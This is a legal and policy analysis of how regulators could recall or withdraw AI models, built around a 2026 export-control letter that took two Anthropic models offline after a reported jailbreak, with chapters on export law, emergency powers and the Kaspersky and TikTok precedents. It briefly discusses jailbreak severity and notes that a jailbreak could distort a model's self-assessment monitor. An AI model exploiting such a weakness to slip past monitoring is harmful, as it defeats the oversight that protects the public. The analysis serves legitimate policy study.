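The FDA method uses different factors, the first of which is whether anyone has already been hurt. Neither side's public account describes an attack that used the technique. Under this method, a jailbreak is no less serious because other models can do the same. If code that exploits a real flaw carries even a remote chance of serious damage, the jailbreak belongs in Class II, and so do the same outputs from every other model that can produce them. A regulator that would have closed the case under the CJS scale might therefore have opened an industry-wide inquiry under the FDA method.

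A rating at or near the bottom is easier to defend than a critical one, because the officials have not published evidence for their much stronger claim. But the score of zero for capability gain is based on Anthropic's own tests.

### Choosing the measure

Even a critical rating does not settle whether to recall the model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A new filter could count as such a mitigation, and Anthropic does not promise to take the model offline.

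CNAS sets out responses that get stricter as the risk rises. The mildest is to patch the jailbreak. Beyond that, a provider can correct its safeguards more broadly, limit access to people who have proved their identity, or cut off the public. Governments can also protect likely targets, for example by helping power companies secure their systems. The choice depends heavily on how long each measure takes. A patch may be enough if it is ready in an hour, but if it will take two weeks and attackers are already using the jailbreak, a suspension may be the only way to protect people in the meantime.

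Research on correcting models after release began with the problem of preparation. In a 2023 paper, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a process based on cybersecurity incident response, with stages for preparing, monitoring, carrying out a correction and recovering. They advised developers to keep control over who can access a model, set up a dedicated team, and agree with business customers in advance that access might be restricted. They also called for a standard approach across the industry, which still does not exist.

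*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June to detect misuse. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to judge whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm it was, and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger monitoring system flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. The researchers say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

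Such monitoring could provide evidence of whether harm is already happening, which is the first thing the FDA asks about. But the figures compare one Anthropic system with another, not with confirmed cases of misuse, and a jailbreak that works on the model might also distort its assessment of the conversation. Even a 1% error rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, so people would have to check the flags before using them to justify a recall.

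The same calculation should include the harm the recall itself would cause. FDA staff consider the "continued availability of essential products" when they review a recall strategy, because patients can suffer if a medicine becomes unavailable. If the recalled model finds software flaws, defenders would bear some of the harm. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, a position the US government has also taken. If so, a shutdown leaves some flaws unrepaired for longer. Customers may also switch to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. These harms grow as more people depend on a model, which gives a regulator a reason to act early, even though that is usually when there is the least evidence.

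Few providers have publicly committed to a threshold for withdrawing a model. Tartaro recommends that organisations set one in advance, based on the risk, the likely impact of a recall and whether a repair is feasible. The obvious place for it is a frontier safety policy, a company's published rules for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

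The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Under it, if a model crossed a danger threshold and Anthropic could not adequately protect it, even with interim measures, Anthropic would take it out of service and substitute a less capable one. Version 3.4 (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has no section of that name. It pairs each threshold with planned protections and with stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The same argument would discourage a provider from recalling its own model while competitors keep selling theirs.

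The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of the leading developers, found that their safety frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, and some do not make clear who has the authority to decide. Unclear authority may matter more in an emergency, when a company could lose hours working out who may switch the model off. Tartaro's guidance recommends that companies name that person beforehand and rehearse a recall. Regulators also lack precise criteria. The EU's AI Act, for instance, refers to a "serious and substantiated concern" without attaching a score.

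## US export control law

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He did not order anyone to switch the models off, but Anthropic could not keep serving either one without risking prosecution, so both went offline. Export law is well suited to stopping a file from leaving the country, but it is much less certain that it covers a foreigner who types a question into a chatbot and reads the answer.

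### How a licence requirement takes a model offline

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US law on exporting "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. BIS applies it through a long rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules can stop a company from serving a model if four conditions hold:

1. The regulations cover the model. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin elsewhere, apart from exceptions such as published material. An item can be a physical product, a piece of software or "technology", which in export law means information needed to develop, make or use something.
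2. The model needs a licence. Coverage alone does not create a licence requirement. One can come from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), from a rule about dangerous uses and users, or from a letter to a particular company.
3. The company exports the model, for instance by sending it abroad or by releasing it to certain people at home.
4. The company has no licence.

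A company that goes ahead anyway breaks the law. Title 50 of the U.S. Code also forbids aiding or permitting a violation, so the cloud companies that resold Fable 5 had their own reason to stop, even though Lutnick had written only to Anthropic.

None of these steps involves a power to recall a product. The provider takes the model offline because it cannot tell which customers it may still serve. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that a cloud service can identify each customer by little more than an email address and an IP address. This fairly describes how hard it is to tell foreigners from Americans, but the provider's own servers are also a chokepoint, which is why Anthropic could shut everyone out within hours.

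A company can also export technology or source code without sending it abroad. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled blueprints in California, the law treats them as exported to India. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status. Anthropic's public statement referred to "foreign nationals", but Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person", so a French employee with a green card could lawfully have kept using both models.

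Commerce normally adds controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can act much faster through an is-informed letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, and that a public restriction often follows. Those letters named a few buyers of a physical product, while the one to Anthropic applied to every foreign person in the world.

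### What the letter required

The letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice.

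That sentence restricts exports of "the Mythos or Fable models" but does not mention remote access. A lawyer could read it as restricting only the transfer of the weights, which would have let Anthropic keep serving customers from its American servers. The company had little reason to test that reading, since it risked criminal penalties. Lutnick's next letter suggests that he did mean to cover access. On 26 June he wrote that safeguards were in place for trusted partners to "access" Mythos 5, and that Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to "export" it to them (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The law firm Mayer Brown also understands the original letter as covering access through an API.

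The 26 June letter cleared more than 100 US institutions. Most of their staff had presumably never been legally barred from receiving the model, because passing technology or software from one American to another inside the United States is not an export. Legally, the letter gave the institutions permission for their foreign employees, whom Lutnick expressly included along with Anthropic's own. In practice, the institutions got the model back because Anthropic no longer had to check anyone's nationality.

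### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of ECRA. The first column below follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*.

| | 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) | 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) |
|---|---|---|
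| What Commerce can control | Any item the regulations cover | Emerging or foundational technology that is essential to national security |
| What has to come first | A finding of "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence use or user | An interagency process that identifies the technology |
| Which countries | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two further groups that include Iran and North Korea | None by name, but the Secretary must consider existing lists of restricted countries |
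| Public consultation | None | A notice and comment period during identification |
| Control by letter | Yes | Yes, as an interim measure |

BIS introduced the military-intelligence controls in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) to carry out an ECRA instruction concerning foreign military intelligence services. The listed users include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A model good at finding and exploiting software flaws would interest them. Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

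A worldwide requirement is harder to justify under a provision about named countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for one. Commerce's best reply is that the provision also covers diversion. Goods meant for a forbidden user often travel first through a country the provision doesn't name. A Russian officer could open an account in Cyprus under a false name, so a licence requirement for Cyprus would help keep the model from Russia. But section 744.22(b) lets BIS require licences for "specific exports", and a requirement covering every use of a product by every foreigner does not seem specific.

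The definition of a military-intelligence "end use" is also narrow. It means developing, operating or maintaining weapons and other listed military items in support of an intelligence unit, so stealing emails with a model's help would not obviously qualify. Commerce can rely on the end user instead, because the provision also applies where an item might reach a military-intelligence organisation. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a Chinese intelligence bureau, but oddly it would also have applied to a British hospital asking to use Fable 5.

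Section 4817 has no such list of countries, and it expressly lets Commerce impose an interim control "by informing a person that a license is required". According to an export control expert cited by Reuters, Commerce had never used this power before. But the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a process set out in the same section. The President must lead that process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies as appropriate, and it must include a public comment period.

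Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They cited the wrong paragraph for the comment period, but the requirement exists. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS head, justified the lack of an interagency review by distinguishing is-informed letters from licence applications, which State, Defense and Energy do review. That answer is adequate for section 744.22, which mentions no other agency, but poor for section 4817, because Congress wrote the interagency process into that law.

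The section lists interim controls as one way of controlling technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which suggests that they apply between identification and a full regulation. Commerce could argue that an "interim" control would be pointless if it had to wait for months of consultation, but the wording doesn't support this very well.

The skipped process would also have required the agencies to consider how far other countries have developed the same technology and whether a control would limit its spread. Anthropic's claim that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code would have been directly relevant. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive ability. Section 4817 is closer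 to the first test, which is stricter. Section 744.22 does not require a comparison with other products, so it better suits a government that wants to act on ability alone.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Even a well-founded fear of foreign spies would not give the Commerce Department authority to act unless Anthropic was exporting something. That depends on whether the supposed export is the weights file, use of the running model, or the text the model returns.

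Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. If Anthropic copied the weights file to a data centre in London, it would be exporting an item from the United States. Letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco open the file would probably be a deemed export.

It is unclear whether the deemed-export rule applies when a foreign engineer in the United States gets access to a model's weights. The rule covers technology and source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine runs. Weights are somewhat like object code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a control on weights in 2025, it classified them in the technology series, so it evidently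 didn't regard them as ordinary software.

A licence requirement for weights would do little to take an API model out of use, because ordinary customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that it would most affect the provider's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to repair the fault. The requirement would be a withdrawal rather than a recall, because it would apply to future transfers of the file and would not bring back a copy already abroad.

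Commerce must show that access to an API model is an export before it can end the model's use. There is a strong argument that access is not an export. Under the regulations, a company releases technology or software when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when the two exchange technology or source code orally or in writing. A Fable 5 customer sees none of the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS itself said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

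BIS has taken a similar view of cloud computing. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. An agency can change its position, but it usually has to explain why, and a private letter to one company is an unusual way to do that.

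The strongest practical argument for Commerce is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can then copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The argument is that if repeated access can reproduce much of what the weights contain, access amounts to a slow release of the technology.

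The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one either. The comparison works well for a foreign student using Fable 5 in Boston, but it is weaker for a customer in Berlin, because sending object code abroad is an export even though showing it to a foreigner in the United States is not. In both cases, the risk of distillation does not justify requiring a licence for a person who asks ten questions a week, though it would be a better reason to act against accounts that send millions.

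Commerce might do better with a rule that BIS added in December 2024 on software keys, the codes that let a customer run a program. A key needs the same licence as the program it unlocks. A login or API key also lets somebody use software, so Commerce could argue that issuing one to a customer abroad requires whatever licence the model would require. But BIS seems to have written the rule for programs that customers already have, since the rule deals at length with renewing a key after the software has been exported. Commerce would also have to classify the model as software, which would weaken its case against foreign users inside the United States, because giving them object code there is not an export.

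Under the current wording, an ordinary conversation with a model is probably not an export of the model, though it might be an export of what the model writes.

Rozenshtein suggests, as an alternative, that a model's working instructions for a cyberattack tool could themselves be "technology" if that term includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and if some such tools are controlled items. The Commerce Department would then no longer have to argue about what access to a model reveals, because the answer itself is sent from an American server to a customer in another country, who can read all of it.

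This theory covers only a small share of what a model produces. The regulations exclude information that does not meet the definition of technology, so a translated menu or a meeting summary would need no licence. They also exclude information that is already public, which would matter if the flaws that Amazon's researchers found were previously known, as Anthropic says. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick named no controlled item that the models help people develop, make or use.

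An order based on outputs would therefore be quite different from the one Anthropic received. It could require a licence before the provider gives foreign users working attack code for certain kinds of target, and the provider could comply by using a filter. Rozenshtein argues that to justify cutting off access altogether, Commerce would have to show that the filters don't work well enough. That would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The Harvard essay objects, however, that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential releases.

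### Weights that are already public

Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published technology and software from export control. They count as published once somebody has made them "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting them on a website open to everyone. BIS can send is-informed letters under section 744.22 only about items the regulations cover, so it could not use one against a model whose weights anyone can download and pass on.

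The word "restrictions" leaves some room for argument because many developers release weights under a licence that limits who may use them or for what purpose. A strict reader might say that such weights are not fully published. Removing the download would not make the weights unpublished while other sites still offer them to everyone.

BIS has made exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun, both of which stay under control after publication. The agency could presumably write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. That would give it legal authority over American companies that host the weights or send them abroad, but it would not affect copies on servers in countries that ignore the rule. It would also invite a free-speech challenge.

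The timing of a letter matters more than the exception. Unpublished weights are as subject to export control as any other secret technology, so a letter sent the day before release could at least force the developer to ask a court whether it may go ahead. A letter sent after release would have no effect, because the published weights would no longer be subject to export control.

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the same exclusion to escape the June order. The argument looks weak if only the weights and code count, since Anthropic had published neither for Fable 5. It is stronger if Commerce insists that giving access to the model releases it. Anthropic was offering that access to the general public, and the regulations give subscriptions "available without restriction" to anyone as an example of publication, so Commerce would be conceding that Anthropic had already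 published whatever customers receive through a chat window. Anthropic would still have to show that its terms of service did not restrict what customers could pass on, and the argument would not cover Mythos 5, which only a few approved organisations could use.

### The control on model weights

The Control List had an entry for AI models for a few months. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the entry as covering "closed" weights, which the developer has not published. The rule took effect on 13 January, and companies generally had until 15 May to comply.

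Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Strictly speaking, the control on weights remained, though Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat it as gone. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes the May 2025 announcement as a decision not to enforce the new requirements, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still called it a non-enforcement policy in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. On 17 August 2026, the official text of the regulations still contained a provision on 4E091 weights.

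That provision extends US control to closed weights that a company trains abroad, if the data centre uses certain advanced chips that are themselves under US control, and to later fine-tuned versions. It applies whatever the destination. Commerce could in principle start enforcing it again, which would probably be quicker than writing a new rule, though a company that had relied on the announcement would have grounds to complain.

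Reviving the entry would not have solved Lutnick's problem in June, because it covers a model's file but not its use. It would also have meant adopting a policy that his department had denounced a year earlier. Mayer Brown proposes another route, a holding category called 0Y521 where BIS can place an item while it decides on a permanent classification. Commerce would have to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so every developer could see whether its models were covered, and Anthropic would not have been the only company affected.

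### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress were trying to extend export law to remote access before Fable 5 existed. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports, and that the bill would let the agency regulate remote access alongside exports and transfers. Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China.

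The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, including the internet, from somewhere other than where the item is. This definition covers much more than chips, and it fits a customer using a model through an API fairly well. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that, as a safeguard, officials would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. An order like the one in June would probably satisfy the House version if the model itself counts as a controlled item.

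The U.S. Senate's version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December, is narrower and would not have supported the action against Fable 5. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it covers items on the Control List, "infrastructure" services that rent out computing power, and users connected with countries such as China. Fable 5 was a finished service, Lutnick did not place it on the list, and most of the people who lost access had no connection to those countries.

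Latham & Watkins (2026) reported that the House bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee, and at the end of June Mayer Brown still described it as pending. Critics of the Anthropic order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that Commerce already had. The Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that ECRA does not "explicitly address" remote access. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about existing law, and courts tend to give little weight to an unfinished bill when they interpret an older statute. The BIS advisory opinions are better evidence because they record how the agency understood its own rules.

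BIS has influenced remote access through its controls on hardware. Under a January 2026 rule, a company that wants to sell certain advanced chips to China can get a case-by-case review only if it meets conditions that include safeguards on who uses the chips remotely (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The chip is clearly an export, so Commerce can control access through conditions on the export licence. It has no such licence to attach conditions to when a model runs in an American data centre.

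### Policy since the order

When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he ended the licence requirement without disowning the reasoning behind it, and Commerce kept the option of reimposing it. An Anthropic customer had already challenged Commerce's authority in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. The withdrawal left everyone in an unsettled position, which is why the law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

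In July, legislators asked Kessler whether the administration would set public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models. He replied, "I think that's going to happen," according to MLex. At the same hearing, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". By mid-August, BIS had not added any mention of model access to the regulations' definitions of "export" and "release", whose wording dated from 2016 and 2023 respectively.

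For now, Kessler pointed developers to the voluntary framework in the executive order of 2 June. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that doubts that those tools are legal would still have to decide, within hours of receiving a letter, whether to keep its model online and risk criminal charges.

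## US emergency powers and controls on foreign technology

Export law covers what Americans send to foreigners, so it is little help against a foreign model that Americans use at home. It is also doubtful that export law covers an American model that stays on American servers. Five other federal powers might fill these gaps. Three, covering economic emergencies, foreign technology and TikTok, require a foreign connection. Congress wrote the other two, the Defense Production Act and the Communications Act, with factories and radio stations in mind.

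| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can order | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | The President, usually acting through the Treasury or Commerce | A ban or limits on transactions involving a foreign country or national | A foreign model, subject to an exception for information; a US model only for foreign customers |
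| Foreign-technology rules (Executive Order 13873) | An "undue or unacceptable" risk from technology whose supplier is subject to a foreign adversary | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other agencies | An end to sales, updates, services and resale, or conditions on them | A model from an adversary country, and US products built on it; not a purely US model |
| The TikTok law | For ByteDance, none beyond the law itself; for other companies, a finding of a significant threat | Congress for ByteDance, the President for others | App stores and hosting companies must stop carrying the app | ByteDance's AI apps, but few other foreign chatbots and no US model |
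| Defense Production Act, Title I | A judgement that the order would promote the national defence | The President, or agencies acting for him | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Neither, except by an untested indirect route |
| Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. § 606 | A proclamation of war or national emergency | The President | Closure or takeover of communications equipment | Either, in theory, by shutting down the equipment it runs on |

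### Economic emergencies

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the law behind most US sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes in substantial part from abroad, and can then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents declare such emergencies readily. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of federal powers by the Institute for Law & AI, found that IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the modern procedure.

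Some of these emergencies last for years. President Obama declared one in 2015 over hacking from abroad, and the Biden administration used it to propose a rule that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers who train powerful models. So a president worried about foreign hackers using Fable 5 might not have needed to declare a new emergency.

LawAI suggests that the government could use IEEPA to require foreign developers to meet safety conditions before selling a model in the United States, or to require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. A sale by an American company to an American customer normally involves no foreign interest, so IEEPA does not cover it. But an order covering every foreign customer could take a model offline for everyone, as happened in June 2026.

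IEEPA has an advantage over export law because the government would not have to show that answering a prompt exports anything. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter that took Fable 5 offline in an afternoon.

Courts have also become warier of broad claims under emergency statutes. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the emergency tariffs President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. A ban on selling AI access to foreigners would be easier to defend than a tariff, since IEEPA expressly lets the President prohibit transactions.

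### The exception for information

The Berman Amendment of 1988 may be a bigger obstacle because it denies the President any power under IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The statute's examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

The exception helped defeat the first attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not the videos. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban before it took effect, partly because closing the app would indirectly stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad.

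It is uncertain whether an AI model would get the same protection. A model's answers resemble the items in the statute because people read them, but the Treasury applies the exception only to material that already exists, and a model generates its answer after the customer asks. Model weights are complete before anyone downloads them, but people can't read them. LawAI describes weights as purely functional in its discussion of the constitutional right to free speech, and it leaves open whether sending them abroad would fall under the Berman Amendment.

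The 2020 rulings suggest an argument that avoids this problem, namely that closing a chatbot indirectly restricts text, just as closing a video app indirectly restricts videos. Legion Legaltech, which is suing over the June 2026 order, argues that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. The Harvard essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis for that order than export law, partly because of the exception for informational materials.

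Free-speech law could limit an order even where the Berman Amendment does not apply. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still classes restrictions on open release or API access as a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow.

### The foreign-technology rules

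Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, uses IEEPA to address foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the Secretary can ban a transaction if the technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and poses an undue or unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety. The list of adversaries includes China and Russia.

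The rules target imports, so they would have been a poor basis for the order against Anthropic, an American company. But they could apply to an American product that contains a Chinese model. In a letter to Lutnick, the Republican senator Tom Cotton names two such products: Airbnb's chatbot, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, and a Cursor coding agent based on Moonshot's Kimi (Cotton 2026).

Commerce can act against one supplier or a whole class of products. In January 2025 it issued a rule banning Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars from the 2027 model year. A similar rule on AI models could cover every Chinese developer at once. Because the rules depend on IEEPA, a developer or an American host could still invoke the Berman Amendment.

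### The Kaspersky ban

The 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Moscow-based maker of antivirus programs, is the closest the United States has come to completing a withdrawal of software from its whole market. It was the first prohibition under Executive Order 13873 (Covington, *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule*, 2024).

The Kaspersky case took almost three years, whereas Anthropic had a few hours of telephone calls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the Justice Department referred Kaspersky to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, met with it twice that year and sent it a proposed ban in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in writing in January 2024, and Commerce asked for more detail before Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the final ban on 14 June.

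Commerce said it banned Kaspersky's software because of what Russia could do through the company, not because of how well the software caught viruses. Russian law requires the company to help the country's security service on request, which Kaspersky did not dispute. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, so Kaspersky employees could use it to collect sensitive files or install malicious code. They could also withhold updates to leave chosen targets exposed.

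Kaspersky offered to change its US staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. Commerce rejected the offer because employees in Russia would still have access to the systems and engineers abroad would still write most of the code.

The department announced the ban on 20 June 2024 and applied it in two stages:

- From 20 July, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with US customers for the banned products.
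- From 29 September, it could not send them virus signatures or software updates, or run its cloud network for analysing suspicious files on their computers. Resale of the software, and its integration into other companies' products, also became illegal.

The ban exempted training, consulting and threat reports that were purely informational. Kaspersky announced that it would start closing its US operations on 20 July because the business was no longer viable (International Trade Insights, 2024).

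Nobody had to uninstall the software. Crosby (2024), in *BIS's OICTS issues first Final Determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software*, told businesses that they could keep using it without penalty, but that it would no longer get the signatures it needs to be effective. The first stage was a withdrawal in the sense used here. The second was closer to a recall, because it switched off the cloud service and left the installed program to become useless.

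Kaspersky went further than the ban required. In September 2024 it used an update to replace its software on many American customers' computers with UltraAV, an antivirus program from the US company Pango. Some customers complained that a program they had never heard of had appeared without warning. A supplier with a working update channel can evidently carry out a recall on machines it does not own.

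A ban on the same terms would affect an AI model differently depending on where it runs. A Chinese developer would have to cut off its American API customers on the second date, because it serves them continuously. A language model running on a company's own computers does not need daily updates, so it would work as well after that date as before, and the developer would have no way to remove it. The clauses on resale and integration would matter more, since they could stop American cloud companies from renting out the model and software companies from building it into their products.

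### The TikTok law

After the courts blocked the 2020 ban, Congress passed a dedicated law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, in April 2024. The Act does not depend on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment does not limit it. It gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's US business. After that date, app stores could not distribute or update the app for people in the United States, and hosting companies could not provide the services that kept it running. The Act does not penalise users.

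Intermediaries had a strong reason to obey, because they could be fined up to $5,000 for each US user who got access through them. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fine could in theory reach around $850 billion. Few companies would risk that for one customer, however sure they were that nobody would enforce the law.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to President-elect Trump, but TikTok said its service providers needed a firmer assurance. TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Around midday on 19 January, TikTok began restoring service after Trump promised to delay enforcement and said the companies involved would face no liability. He signed an order to that effect the next day.

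Apple and Google did not offer TikTok again until 13 February, after the new attorney general wrote to reassure them. For almost four weeks, existing users could keep using the app, but new users could not download it from either store. The brief recall had become a withdrawal, mostly because Apple and Google were more cautious than the other companies. ByteDance transferred control of the US business to a mostly American-owned joint venture in January 2026.

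The shutdown also affected Gauth, an AI homework helper, which was on Apple's list of unavailable ByteDance apps. The list also included Marvel Snap, a card game made by a Californian studio and published by a ByteDance subsidiary. American developers can therefore lose their distribution if a foreign company publishes their product.

Few other AI products fit the law. It names ByteDance, but the President can add another company only if it runs a service with over a million monthly users on which people can see content that other users post. A chatbot that holds private conversations does not obviously qualify. Congress could use the same method with a broader definition, with cloud companies and sites that host model weights taking the place of app stores. That would work well against a model offered through an API, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to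 ban Chinese AI models* warns that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

### Measures against Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered using several of these tools against Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, Commerce drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes three other ideas from that year:

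- Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

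A source told Axios that an Entity List designation would effectively cut off American access to the laboratories' models. The legal effect is narrower, because the list restricts what Americans supply to a company, and someone who downloads its published weights supplies it with nothing. A designation might still deter cautious corporate lawyers. The hosting order would have been closer to the TikTok law, since it would have put the risk on American intermediaries. Many of them might have dropped the models without a formal ban.

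The US has delayed some of these measures for diplomatic reasons. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration waited to avoid friction with Beijing. That was in June, the same month Commerce restricted an American company's models within a day.

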